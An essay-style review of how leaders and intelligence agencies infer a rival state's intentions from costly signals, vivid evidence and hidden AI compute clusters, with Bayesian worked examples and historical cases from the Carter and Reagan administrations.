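# Vivid discoveries and costly signals in leaders' judgments of a rival's intentions

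## How governments try to read a rival's intentions

Governments work hard to find out what rival states plan to do. They cannot observe a plan directly, so they infer it from treaties, troop movements, speeches, weapons, conversations between leaders, and occasionally a building the rival meant to keep hidden. Underestimating and overestimating a rival's hostility are both dangerous. In *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann (2015) points out that Britain and France might have behaved differently in the 1930s had they understood Nazi Germany's aims, while the United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly took each other's conduct during the Cold War for more threatening than it was.

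Suppose a satellite finds a guarded compound in a rival state, with its own power supply and rows of cooling equipment, and analysts conclude it houses a large number of AI chips. The rival never declared the compound. A year earlier, the same state publicly accepted limits on its AI development, let foreign inspectors into its known data centers and shut down some profitable operations to comply. Both facts are true, but they suggest different intentions. Which should a leader give more weight when judging the rival's plans, and which will the leader actually give more weight? The first question is about the logic of evidence and the second is about how people in government behave, so answering one does not settle the other.

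### AI clusters and the reasons to hide them

An AI cluster is a large set of linked AI chips, with power and cooling, that a developer uses to train or run AI models. Analysts often measure its size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. About 10,000 H100s draw roughly 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) in *How to Catch a GPU*. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a figure of about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, and an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. A cluster of 10,000 chips is therefore a large industrial site, though hundreds of data centers have at least as much capacity.

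A hidden AI cluster is one whose existence, size or purpose the owner conceals from other states. Enough chips are unaccounted for that such clusters could exist. The research group Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world and identified the facilities that house 15% of them, though it searched only for large, visible sites. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that this still leaves between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips with no known owner. If surveillance does expose a secret AI project, it will probably do so by finding a cluster, because, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), chips and data centers are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint.

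When a state hides its most valuable machines, it is easy to think of hostile reasons. The state may be cheating on an agreement, or building a system to coerce others before they can respond. But a state with no such plans may also want to keep these machines out of sight.

A government may hide an AI cluster because it fears theft, sabotage or open attack. Lawfare recommends screening staff and vetting hardware at US data centers that house sensitive AI projects, since an intruder could compromise the equipment. The fear of sabotage has some basis, because *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report that urges a secure American effort, calls for tying that effort to counterintelligence operations that disrupt similar projects by adversaries. A foreign official who reads that has a reason to hide a cluster, whatever the official's own government intends. Brookings' *The national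 security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly attract adversaries who want to disrupt economies or harm rivals. Walls and air defenses help against all these threats, but *AI and ISR*, an essay on surveillance and nuclear forces, points out that concealment has always been cheaper than hardening.

### Intentions, capabilities, motives and resolve

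People who argue about a rival often confuse four different things. *Intentions* are what a state plans to do about the status quo. Keren Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, sorts them into three kinds. An expansionist state is determined to extend its power and influence beyond its borders. An opportunistic state would like a shift in its favor and may have plans to exploit a chance, but holds back when it expects to lose a lot by acting. A status quo state wants to keep its relative position. A plan to seize a neighbor's province, for example, is an expansionist intention.

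*Capabilities* are what a state is able to do. Intelligence is "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them," according to George Tenet, a former director of central intelligence whom Yarhi-Milo quotes. He said that from the mid-1960s on, American intelligence knew roughly how many combat aircraft and warheads the Soviet Union had and where they were. But it did not know what Soviet leaders meant to do with them.

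That gap can be wide with nuclear technology, since the plants that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. When press reports in the early 1990s revealed that Algeria had developed a reactor with Chinese help, some officials in Washington took it as a sign of a weapons program. But the reactor could equally have been for research, and Fuhrmann recounts that the government's own classified assessments stayed tentative. AI clusters are even more ambiguous. Epoch AI concedes, in a passage that 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reproduces, that even after a perfect analysis of a data center, outsiders may not know who is using it.

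A state's *motives* are its reasons for wanting what it wants. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979, US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance judged that the primary motive was defensive. Scholars commonly contrast greed with insecurity, but neither motive determines what a state plans to do. A frightened government may decide to attack first, and a greedy one may do nothing because it is weak. This is a good reason to distinguish motives from intentions. *Understanding the Challenge of China's Rise*, a review of research on how states judge intentions, argues that any theory of the subject needs a definition of intentions distinct from motives, preferences and goals.

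*Resolve* is the willingness to bear costs or to fight over an issue. Jack Snyder's *Robert Jervis* (2000), a survey of Jervis's work, gives the classic example of a nuclear standoff. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that the advantage in such a standoff goes to the side more willing to stand firm as the danger grows for both. Jervis added that this should usually be the side defending the status quo, because people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. So a state can have great resolve without any aggressive intentions.

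For the leader with the satellite picture, the chips and the power supply are evidence of capability. The guards suggest resolve, or at least that the owner would make sacrifices to keep the site. If fear of sabotage explains the secrecy, that fear is a motive. None of this yet shows what the rival intends to do, and a leader who judges intentions by the number of chips is assessing capability instead.

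### Costly signals, cheap talk and indices

A government with hostile plans has good reason to deny them, so theorists have looked for actions that such a government would be unwilling to take. A *costly signal* is an action that is informative because a state with different intentions would have found it too expensive or too constraining. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways of sending one. A state *sinks costs* when it spends something up front that it cannot get back, as when it mobilizes troops. It *ties its hands* when it arranges to suffer later if it goes back on its word. For example, a leader who makes a public threat, knowing that voters will punish a retreat, is punished only if someone defies the threat and the leader then backs down.

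Real actions tend to both sink costs and tie hands, as Slantchev argues of military moves. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds that some costs arrive in installments. A nuclear base on an ally's soil takes money to build, then brings more expense and risk every year it stays open. The limits in the imagined case are also mixed. The rival gave up profitable operations, staked its reputation on a public promise, and must continue to accept inspectors.

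Much of the theory of costly signals developed around resolve. Quek explains the logic as a way for a resolved actor to distinguish itself from an unresolved one. Yarhi-Milo and others apply the same logic to benign and malign intentions. It carries over only if the observer asks whether a malign state would have refused the burden, which matters more than how heavy the burden is. Inspections at declared data centers are a heavy burden for a cheat that has nowhere else to work, but a cheat with an undeclared compound may find them little more trouble than an honest state would. Discovering such a compound therefore gives the observer new evidence and also changes how much the public limits reveal about the rival's intentions. How far a careful observer should then revise a judgment depends on how much more likely each fact would be if the rival were hostile than if it were not.

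*Cheap talk* consists of statements that carry no penalty for the speaker, whether true or false. Governments will say their nuclear programs are peaceful whether they want bombs or electricity, so the claim doesn't help tell them apart. Fuhrmann argues that joining the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty is different because a member must open its plants to inspectors and put its reputation at risk. After West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975, many observers in Moscow and Washington considered the question of West German nuclear weapons settled.

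Costless statements can sometimes inform. Robert Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, describes negotiations in which a threat may damage the whole relationship between two states. A government that cares little about the issue therefore has a reason not to make one, so a threat can be evidence that the issue matters to the government making it. Costly signals may also fail to persuade. Among states able to make bomb material, Fuhrmann found no statistical link between three such signals (treaty commitments, large investments in nuclear power and open talk of building weapons) and how often other countries targeted those states in military disputes. Being targeted is an indirect measure of what other countries believed, but the result is a reason for caution about assuming that governments react to signals as the theory predicts.

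An *index* is evidence that, in an observer's view, the other side did not or could not stage. The idea comes from Jervis, who meant behavior that is too costly to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. Snyder treats "index" as an early name for a costly signal. The two ideas overlap, but it helps to keep them apart, because a state sends a signal to somebody, whereas it may give away an index without wanting to. A hidden compound looks like an excellent index because its owner tried to keep it from view.

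The weak point of an index is that it depends on what the observer believes. Yarhi-Milo gives the example of social unrest in a rival state. An official who thinks that troubled governments start wars as a distraction will see unrest as an index of coming aggression, but a colleague without that theory will not. Likewise, officials need a theory about why states hide things before they can treat a hidden cluster as an index of hostile intentions. The cluster may not even be a true index of capability, if the compound is a decoy.

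### Vivid and pallid information

Cost depends on what the rival did, while *vividness* depends on how the information strikes the person who receives it. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, whose 1980 definition most later writers use, described vivid information as emotionally interesting, concrete and easy to picture, and close in time, in place or to the senses. *Pallid information*, such as a table of weapons holdings or the contents of a doctrinal manual, is abstract and impersonal, but it may be extremely reliable.

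*Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, a chapter of Richards Heuer's 1999 book for CIA analysts, illustrates the danger through the example of a car buyer who has read the repair statistics for Volvos and then overhears a stranger complain about one. The complaint adds only one car to the sample, but the buyer may give it as much weight as all the others combined. Heuer still thought that direct observation should usually prevail when it contradicts an abstract theory or a secondhand report. A leader can reasonably give weight to a picture of a real compound, but would be mistaken to give it more weight, on the question of intentions, than its content supports.

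Evidence about a rival's intentions can be vivid, costly, both or neither, so leaders cannot be sorted into foolish and wise by which kind they attend to. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was both. It was a full-scale use of military power, and President Jimmy Carter took it as a personal betrayal by the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, whom he had met six months before. A private impression of a counterpart is vivid but hardly costly to the counterpart. In an interview with Debenedetti (2016), in *Q&A*, Yarhi-Milo recalled George W. Bush's remark that he had looked Vladimir Putin in the eye and seen his soul. A missile program that grows a little every year is expensive but, to most people, dull. A routine sentence in a communiqué about peaceful purposes is neither costly nor vivid. If a leader's opinion shifts after an event like Afghanistan, researchers cannot tell from the shift alone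 whether the cost or the vividness produced it.

### Who does the judging

Both leaders and intelligence agencies judge a rival's intentions. Leaders do so with a handful of close advisers, as Carter did with Vance and the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. The agencies argue among themselves and then write a coordinated judgment. In the United States the most authoritative of these judgments is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which routinely records dissenting views. The nearest equivalent in 1930s Britain was the reports of the Chiefs of Staff, which combined intelligence from the three armed services.

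Leaders meet their counterparts, and Yarhi-Milo told Debenedetti that they think of themselves as intelligence analysts in those meetings. Actual analysts mostly work from secondhand reports, and according to *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, many have spent less time in the country they study than colleagues elsewhere in government. Yarhi-Milo's *selective attention thesis* holds that leaders and intelligence agencies therefore attend to different indicators of a rival's intentions, and that neither group judges those intentions simply by how costly a signal is.

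It is not obvious where a satellite photograph fits in that division. The vivid evidence in Yarhi-Milo's study is mostly the impressions leaders formed face to face. A picture of a compound is concrete and may be alarming, but the place is far away, and a leader will probably need an analyst to point out the cooling units. The same leader may have shaken hands with the rival's president on the day the two governments announced the limits. In that case the costly signal would be the vivid one, and the leader would learn about the secret site from a briefing paper with an estimate of its power in megawatts.

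## What an exposed secret site should tell a careful observer

We can't fairly call a leader biased for being alarmed by a secret compound until we work out how worried a careful person should be. The usual standard comes from probability theory. The observer starts with an estimate of how likely the rival is to be hostile, then revises it using the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the new evidence would be from a hostile rival than from a benign one. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is useless for judging hostility, however alarming it may be on other grounds.

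### Why expense alone proves nothing

Costly signaling theory explains why some actions have likelihood ratios far from 1. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they sink costs or tie their hands. If they send the signal and someone challenges them, they respond.

That result depends on the two methods being separate and on sunk costs not making fighting more attractive relative to giving in. Mobilizing troops doesn't meet these conditions, because it also improves a state's chances of winning a war. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, modeled mobilization as both methods at once and found that bluffing became possible. So a leader may order a large, expensive military move without meaning to fight.

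Yoder (2026) states in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a credible signal has to be one that would be costly to a dishonest sender, though it need not be costly to an honest one. Suppose that any government, hostile or benign, would spend $20 billion on a national AI cluster. The spending then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't help an observer tell the two kinds of government apart. The same would be true of $200 billion if both kinds would spend that too. Letting a foreign engineer read an electricity meter is much better evidence than the $200 billion, because it might do almost no harm to an honest state but ruin a cheating one.

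*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2003) applies a version of the same condition to states that want to show they are harmless. They can do so if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

Fearon's two mechanisms differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does next. Quek saw that these two properties allow four combinations, so he added the two missing mechanisms. The examples in the last column apply the scheme to an AI agreement and are not Quek's.

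| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does keeping its word change the cost? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Destroying a stock of chips |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender earns some of it back | Refitting a training center for commercial work, which pays off only if the state stays out of training |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Hosting resident inspectors every year |
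| Tied hands | Later | Yes, breaking its word brings the penalty | A public promise that voters would punish the leader for breaking |

With installment costs, the observer has to guess whether the sender will keep bearing them. Sometimes the sender has no choice, because dismantling something would cost more than maintaining it. Often, though, the sender could stop, and Quek argues that the installments may then need some form of tied hands to back them up. Inspections mostly belong in this weaker group, since a rival that has admitted inspectors for a year can expel them the next. An observer should therefore credit the rival with the burdens it will probably bear, which may be fewer than the agreement lists.

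The idea of reducible costs explains why inexpensive steps with no military use can be informative. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet military intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Such preparations would reduce the toll of a war, so a government that was bluffing had less reason to make them. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, received the report shortly before he wrote to propose a settlement. Two other alarming reports reached him at about the same time, so the hospital report may have mattered less than the timing suggests. General Carl Spaatz of the US Air Force thought that civilian bomb shelters could be among the most significant indicators of Soviet intentions, for much the same reason.

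An analyst studying a hidden compound could look for features that would be useful to the owner only if it acted on a hostile plan. Thick walls and spare generators don't qualify, because they would also be useful to an owner that only feared sabotage.

Accepting limits and inspections is supposed to show a state's good intentions, but Yoder argues that good intentions are systematically harder to show than resolve. One reason is that reassuring gestures tend to harm even honest states. Inspectors who can verify a data center can also learn how to steal from it or disable it, so a benign government may refuse them, which makes a hostile government's refusal less revealing. Power also shifts, so a state that trails in AI may cooperate only while others can punish it. Finally, observers struggle to tell which issue motivated a state's actions. After a secret compound is exposed, a hostile owner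 has every incentive to say it serves a purpose its rivals care little about, such as domestic policing.

Hostile states can also make gestures of good faith. In the model of *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), when a reassuring gesture is moderately costly, states with bad intentions sometimes make the same gesture as ordinary ones. Observers then learn something from it, but not enough to be sure which kind of state they face.

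An inspection agreement can serve as a commitment and as a signal, roles that scholars commonly treat as alternatives, according to Martin (2010) in *International Institutions*. As a commitment, it restricts what a member can do later, whatever the member wants. Membership is also informative as a signal because some states would not have joined. An undeclared compound weakens the agreement in both roles. The absence of a commitment is weaker evidence. Reiter (2025) argues in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on tied hands, that leaders generally avoid tying their hands and prefer flexible commitments. If so, an observer learns little when a particular rival refuses to bind itself.

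### Secret sites and staged ones

Jervis distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). He took up the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea that people manage the impressions they give and, as Snyder recounts, applied it to the bargaining problems that Schelling had studied. Signals in his sense can be easy to send, and he was puzzled that governments rely on them so much when the other side has good reason to discount them. In a passage that Quek quotes, he wrote that even President John F. Kennedy's naval blockade of Cuba "could have been a bluff."

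A site that its owner meant to keep secret is an index, meaning evidence the owner did not arrange for an audience. An observer can therefore reasonably give it more weight than a speech or a guided tour of a declared data center. A leader who reacts more strongly to the secret compound than to the rival's assurances is not necessarily making a mistake. But to infer hostility, the leader still needs the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely a hostile rival is to build such a site in secret than a non-hostile one.

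A site that its owner meant others to find is a signal. In a dispute over territory or trade, a state gains by looking more determined than it is, so it may want its rivals to discover a compound. Yoder describes this as the normal incentive in coercive bargaining, where states seek concessions by exaggerating how far they will go. A staged discovery could therefore come from a weak state. Some strong states have reason to keep a site secret, since Trager points out that a state resolved to fight may hide its resolve so that the other side does not prepare.

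An analyst can distinguish a real secret from a staged one by asking what the owner did to prevent discovery and what it lost when the site was found. An uncovered compound that appears in satellite pictures a week before negotiations may be staged. The secret was probably real if the owner had disguised the heat from the cooling units, bought the chips through front companies and lost a trade agreement when the site was exposed. Some cases will fall in between, because a government may hide a site while assuming that somebody will find it in a few years.

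Hiding a large industrial site is expensive. The owner may have to give up cheap grid power, experienced foreign contractors and open purchasing, and keep paying for guards and silence. The discovery can therefore be evidence of cost as well as secrecy, and some people will feel that nobody would go to such trouble for an innocent purpose. The condition about who would pay applies here too, because a benign government that fears sabotage will also pay for concealment, up to the value of what it is protecting. The expense counts against the owner only to the extent that fear of sabotage cannot explain it, for instance if walls and air defenses would have given the same protection for less money. That will seldom be the case if concealment is usually cheaper than hardening, as *AI and ISR* holds.

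### A worked example

The arithmetic is easiest with odds. A 20% chance that the rival is hostile means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The numbers that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often hostile or benign states hide AI clusters. "Hostile" means the rival plans to use AI to overturn the status quo, and "benign" covers everything else. This division is crude, since it counts a state waiting for an opportunity as benign.

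Suppose a hostile state would hide a cluster 80% of the time and a benign one 50% of the time, because benign states fear theft and sabotage too. The discovery has a likelihood ratio of 80/50, or 1.6. It raises the odds that the state is hostile from 0.25 to 0.4, or the probability from 20% to about 29%, so a careful observer should be only moderately more worried than before.

The rival also accepted inspections. Suppose that a hostile state would do so 10% of the time and a benign one 40% of the time. The ratio is 0.25, so this evidence cuts the odds that the rival is hostile to a quarter of what they were. It is stronger evidence than the discovery, which multiplies the odds by 1.6. If the two facts are independent, meaning that accepting inspections makes neither kind of state more or less likely to hide a site, the observer can multiply the odds by both ratios, which gives a probability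 of hostility of about 9%. The observer should therefore be less suspicious of the rival than before learning either fact, even though one of them was the existence of a secret AI compound.

| What the observer takes into account | Likelihood ratio | New odds | Chance that the rival is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | None | 0.25 | 20% |
| The hidden site alone | 1.6 | 0.40 | 29% |
| The inspections alone | 0.25 | 0.06 | 6% |
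| Both, as independent facts | 0.4 | 0.10 | 9% |
| The site at an exaggerated ratio, without the inspections | 8 | 2.00 | 67% |
| Both, when the site breaches the inspection agreement | 2.5 | 0.63 | 38% |

The observer who reaches 67% has made two separate mistakes, treating the discovery as eight times as likely if the rival is hostile and forgetting the inspections. Exaggerating the site's significance alone would give 33%, and forgetting the inspections alone would give 29%. A researcher who sees only the 67% can't tell how much each mistake contributed.

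However, independence is a doubtful assumption. If the agreement obliged the rival to declare every large cluster, then the hidden compound is a breach, and states that sign such agreements probably differ in how often they break them. Suppose that a hostile state signs only as a cover and always hides a site, while a benign signatory hides one 10% of the time. Then 10% of hostile states both sign and hide a site, compared with 4% of benign states (10% of the 40% that sign). The ratio is 2.5, so the probability that the rival is hostile is about 38%, roughly four times the result of the independent calculation.

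Once the rival has signed, the discovery alone has a ratio of 10, because a hostile signatory is certain to hide a site and a benign one has a 10% chance of doing so. The observer who said eight therefore did not exaggerate the importance of a breach, but forgot that the rival's signature had lowered the estimate to 6% before anyone found the compound.

Under the same assumptions, if 80% of hostile states and 50% of benign ones hide clusters overall, the rates among states that never signed must be about 78% and 77%. A secret cluster in one of those states would therefore be almost no evidence of its intentions. In this example, nearly all of the information comes from the broken promise. So it matters a great deal whether the agreement covered undeclared sites or only gave inspectors access to a list of known data centers, and a leader might do well to ask a lawyer about that before reacting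 to the photograph.

The 38% also depends on the guess about how many benign signatories would hide a site. It falls to 17% if 30% of them would, and rises to 76% if only 2% would. Two officials who agree about everything else can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how often a frightened but harmless government cheats on inspections.

### Sites that nobody has found

The observer learns that someone found a site, which is slightly different from learning that the rival hid one. If agencies are equally good at finding the sites of hostile and benign states, this difference doesn't affect the calculation. But hostile states may be better at hiding their sites. Suppose that agencies find 30% of the clusters that hostile states hide and 50% of those that benign states hide. The chance of a discovery is then 24% for a hostile rival (30% of the 80% that hide one) and 25%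 for a benign rival (50% of the 50% that hide one), so the discovery is no longer evidence of hostility.

A discovery can also raise the estimate of how many sites remain hidden. An observer might give the rival a 60% chance of having no secret sites, a 30% chance of having one and a 10% chance of having four, for an expected number of 0.7. A search then has a one in four chance of spotting each site. If it finds nothing, the expected number falls to about 0.4. If it finds exactly one, the expected number still hidden rises to about 1.1, because a search is more likely to succeed against a state that has several sites. An official who asks what else is hidden after a discovery may therefore be reasoning well.

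Finding a secret cluster should raise the observer's estimate of how many remain hidden only if the observer is unsure how much the rival hides. If the rival could afford only one secret cluster, finding it would leave none hidden, and a good count of the rival's missing chips could similarly limit the estimate. Even when the estimate should rise, it is directly an estimate of the rival's capability. To infer hostile intentions from several hidden clusters, the observer must again ask whether a benign state would have had fewer, and even a benign government has an obvious reason to spread its chips over several places if it fears an attack.

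Intelligence agencies tend to find more secret sites in the countries they search more closely. Suppose two rivals have ten secret sites each, and an agency finds five in the country it watches closely but only one in the other. Its record will make the first country look more secretive, though both hide the same number of sites. If the agency responds by searching even harder in the first country, the record will grow more lopsided even if neither government does anything new.

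Search effort also skews which kinds of evidence get used. According to Yarhi-Milo, intelligence organizations typically prioritize collecting and analyzing data on an adversary's military inventory, and over time they build up deep knowledge that they use to predict intentions. A leader who hears mostly about military hardware may be reacting sensibly to evidence that was one-sided from the start.

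Agencies will tend to underestimate how often benign governments hide AI clusters, because they have much less reason to search for the secret clusters of friendly governments. Most of the concealment they know about will be by states they already distrusted. The resulting likelihood ratio will therefore tend to be too high. Analysts could partly correct for this by reporting, along with what they found, how many places they examined, in which countries, and how many held nothing.

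### How to tell bias from sound updating

Two leaders can look at the same photograph, disagree about the rival afterwards and both be reasoning correctly, because the probability standard does not require them to start with the same beliefs. If one starts at 60% and the other at 10%, and both apply the ratio of 1.6, they end at about 71% and 15%. For Yarhi-Milo, the test is therefore that the same costly signal should move two observers in the same way if they have the same prior beliefs and are equally uncertain. She adds that evidence against a belief should always weaken it a little, or at least lower confidence in it, so a leader who does not respond at all to strong contrary evidence fails the test.

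Two observers with the same starting point may have different theories about why states hide things. One has read about plans to sabotage foreign AI projects and expects benign governments to hide their chips, while the other has never considered that possibility. They will apply different ratios to the same discovery, even if neither is reacting to its drama. A researcher can deal with this by asking each observer beforehand how often each kind of state would hide a cluster and how often each would accept inspections. The answers imply a particular estimate for a state that does both. An observer who gave the figures in the worked example, treated the two facts as independent, and then estimated 67% has contradicted their own stated beliefs.

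To find out whether vividness caused the departure, the researcher has to vary only the vividness. One group could see a photograph of the compound while another reads a line in a table with the same location, size and power supply. The likelihood ratio is the same for both, so if both groups are equally sure the compound exists, a difference in their estimates would be an effect of presentation. The groups must be equally sure because people may sensibly trust a photograph more than a line in a table.

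As a last check, the researcher asks the observer before a search begins what they would conclude if it found a hidden cluster, and if it found none. On the figures above, an empty result should lower the estimate from 20% to 9% if the search was certain to find any hidden site, and by less if the search was less reliable. Some observers will answer that an empty result would only prove how well the rival hides things. But no set of likelihoods can justify becoming more suspicious both when the search finds a site and when it doesn't.

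## What the archives show about leaders and intelligence agencies

Historians have to rely on what people wrote and said at the time and what they remembered later, because they can't ask past leaders how they would have reacted to hypothetical events. Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former policymakers and intelligence officers, to find out which evidence shaped judgments of a rival's long-term plans. She studied British views of Nazi Germany from 1934 to 1939, and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term.

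For each episode, she compared the views of the leader and a few senior advisers with the intelligence agencies' coordinated reports. She then checked for covariance, meaning whether opinions changed in the expected direction when the supposed cause changed. She also used process tracing, which means following the reasons people gave as their views developed. If a president grows alarmed while a rival is building missiles but never mentions the missiles when explaining the alarm, the timing is only weak evidence that the missiles caused it.

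Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish whether anyone judged the rival correctly, because that would have required knowing what Hitler and the Soviet leaders believed about their own plans. She also left out the best-known way of tying hands, public statements that voters might punish a leader for going back on, because scholars usually consider these relevant to crises. Her study therefore covers only some costly signals.

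### Three explanations

The *capabilities thesis* holds that observers infer a rival's intentions from its military power. John Mearsheimer argues that governments must assume the worst about one another, so a powerful rival is dangerous. Charles Glaser treats a military buildup as a costly signal that can persuade others that a state wants more than security. By his reasoning, a rival that cuts its forces should look less hostile.

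According to the *behavior thesis*, observers judge a rival's intentions by its costly actions other than arming. Yarhi-Milo looked for three kinds: joining or leaving binding international institutions, sending troops into weaker countries or bringing them home, and signing or breaking arms control agreements. An arms treaty could support either this thesis or the capabilities thesis, since signing is an action and the treaty may also shrink an arsenal. She used timing to tell them apart. Observers who respond to behavior should change their minds when the rival signs, while those who respond to capabilities should wait until the weapons are gone.

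Her own selective attention thesis combines a hypothesis about leaders with one about agencies. The first, the *subjective credibility hypothesis*, is that a costly act influences leaders only if they regard it as informative. A hawk may dismiss a troop withdrawal as a trick or a result of economic trouble, while a less suspicious colleague accepts it as evidence of a change of policy. Leaders also have their own theories about which behavior reveals a state's aims, and they may give great weight to vivid evidence that cost the rival nothing.

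In the book that followed, *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Yarhi-Milo made vividness a separate hypothesis and focused on two kinds of vivid evidence. One is the impression a leader forms when meeting the rival's leaders. The other is the *litmus test*, in which a leader believes they have told the rival what would prove its good intentions and then watches for the response. The rival may pass the test without intending its behavior as a response.

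Yarhi-Milo expected personal impressions to matter most to leaders who have the authority to act on their own judgment, especially if they are confident and distrust bureaucratic reports. She also expected impressions to matter more when other information is scarce or contradictory, and less when the counterpart seems too weak at home to decide anything.

To explain how agencies judge intentions, she proposed the *organizational expertise hypothesis*. Agencies specialize in counting armies, which are based in known garrisons, hold exercises and are too big to hide. There is no straightforward method for working out what a rival intends, so when a government asks, the agencies answer from what they know best. She compares them to Isaiah Berlin's hedgehog, which knows one big thing.

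This hypothesis and the capabilities thesis predict nearly the same conduct by agencies but different conduct by leaders. If everyone judged intentions by counting weapons, the capabilities thesis would be a sufficient explanation, but if only the agencies did so, the explanation would have to lie in how agencies work. The study's argument depends mostly on this comparison between leaders and agencies.

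Yarhi-Milo also picked episodes in which the rival theses seemed likely to hold. Germany rearmed so heavily and quickly in the 1930s that leaders should have inferred its intentions from its arsenal, if they ever make such inferences. In the late 1980s, Mikhail Gorbachev took a series of very costly reassuring steps, so evidence for the behavior thesis should have been easy to find.

### Carter, Brzezinski and Vance

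Carter and his advisers had plenty of evidence of both kinds. American officials believed that the Soviet Union was modernizing its forces and that by 1980 or 1981 it would be able to destroy about four-fifths of America's Minuteman missile silos. The Soviet Union also involved itself in 26 conflicts between 1975 and 1980, usually covertly or at a low level, but it used its own forces directly in Ethiopia in 1978 and in Afghanistan from the end of 1979.

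Carter, Zbigniew Brzezinski and Cyrus Vance all judged the Soviet Union mainly by its conduct, but they disagreed about what the conduct meant. Brzezinski had come into office more suspicious than the others. In February 1978 he sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behavior into benign, neutral and malignant, with no entry for Soviet weapons. By early 1979 he was convinced that the interventions in Africa belonged to a "grand design." Vance thought the Soviets were intervening there as opportunities came up. Carter wavered, trusting Moscow less as the fighting in Ethiopia went on but still thinking it opportunistic. Like Vance, he refused to draw a larger conclusion from the discovery of a Soviet brigade in Cuba in 1979.

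In a television interview in January 1980, Carter said that the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had changed his opinion of the Soviets' ultimate goals more than anything else they had done while he was president. His stated reason concerned Soviet conduct rather than his own feelings. The Soviet Union had sent its own troops into a nonaligned country, which he considered a radical departure from its policy since the Second World War.

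But Carter was also angry. After meeting Leonid Brezhnev in Vienna in June 1979, he had proudly told Congress that the two had come to understand each other better "as leaders and as men." When Brezhnev later told him that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, Carter took it as an insult to his intelligence. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein, whom Yarhi-Milo cites, attribute part of his reaction to *egocentric bias*, the tendency to overestimate how much other people's actions are aimed at oneself.

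Vance called the invasion an aberration. He understood why colleagues thought it a sign of expansionist plans, but long afterwards he still saw the Soviet Union as opportunistic. Both men were judging the same act, which was equally costly to Moscow in either case, so cost alone can't explain why only one of them changed his mind.

The intelligence agencies were also divided, though over a different question. The CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau considered the Soviet Union opportunistic, while the Defense Intelligence Agency and the armed services' own agencies considered it expansionist. Each agency's view of Soviet intentions followed its view of Soviet strength. Agencies that thought Moscow was confident in its military power expected it to become more aggressive, and those that rated its forces lower expected more moderation. In a 1979 National Intelligence Estimate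 (NIE), the director of central intelligence, Stansfield Turner, wrote that over the next three to five years the Soviets would probably seek as much political advantage as they could from their growing superiority. The agencies hardly referred to other kinds of costly acts when reasoning about Soviet aims.

Brzezinski also knew about the buildup, and it would have helped his case. In October 1977 he warned Carter that Soviet programs were going beyond what deterrence required, but in the same report he admitted he didn't know why.

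### Reagan, Shultz and Weinberger

Vivid early meetings with Gorbachev were not enough to change Reagan's mind about Soviet intentions. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, and he began his second term still convinced that it wanted to expand. He met Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985, but the following month he said that Gorbachev remained dedicated to traditional Soviet goals. They met again in Reykjavik in October 1986, and Reagan did not begin to revise his opinion of Soviet intentions until 1987.

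Reagan's view changed in 1987 and 1988, as Gorbachev took steps that required sacrifices or were hard to reverse. Gorbachev accepted a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that required larger cuts from the Soviet side. In April 1988 his troops started to leave Afghanistan, which Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, took to mean that Moscow no longer insisted on keeping every communist government in power. Gorbachev also proposed competitive elections, term limits and an independent judiciary. According to Mark Haas, whose research Yarhi-Milo cites, greater tolerance of dissent had not convinced most American leaders that Gorbachev was committed to liberal reform, but his proposals to change institutions did. At the Moscow summit in May 1988, Reagan said that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era.

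When Reagan explained the change, though, he kept returning to Gorbachev himself. He wrote of a "chemistry" between them that had produced something close to friendship. He also set litmus tests. He had privately given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and in late 1987 some of them began to receive exit permits. Letting a few people emigrate was a small concession by Moscow, and Soviet troops were still fighting in Afghanistan, but Reagan counted the permits among the "real deeds" he was now seeing.

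Shultz likewise came to trust the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. In September 1987 Shevardnadze told him privately that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan within a year, and Shultz believed him. Gorbachev announced the withdrawal months later.

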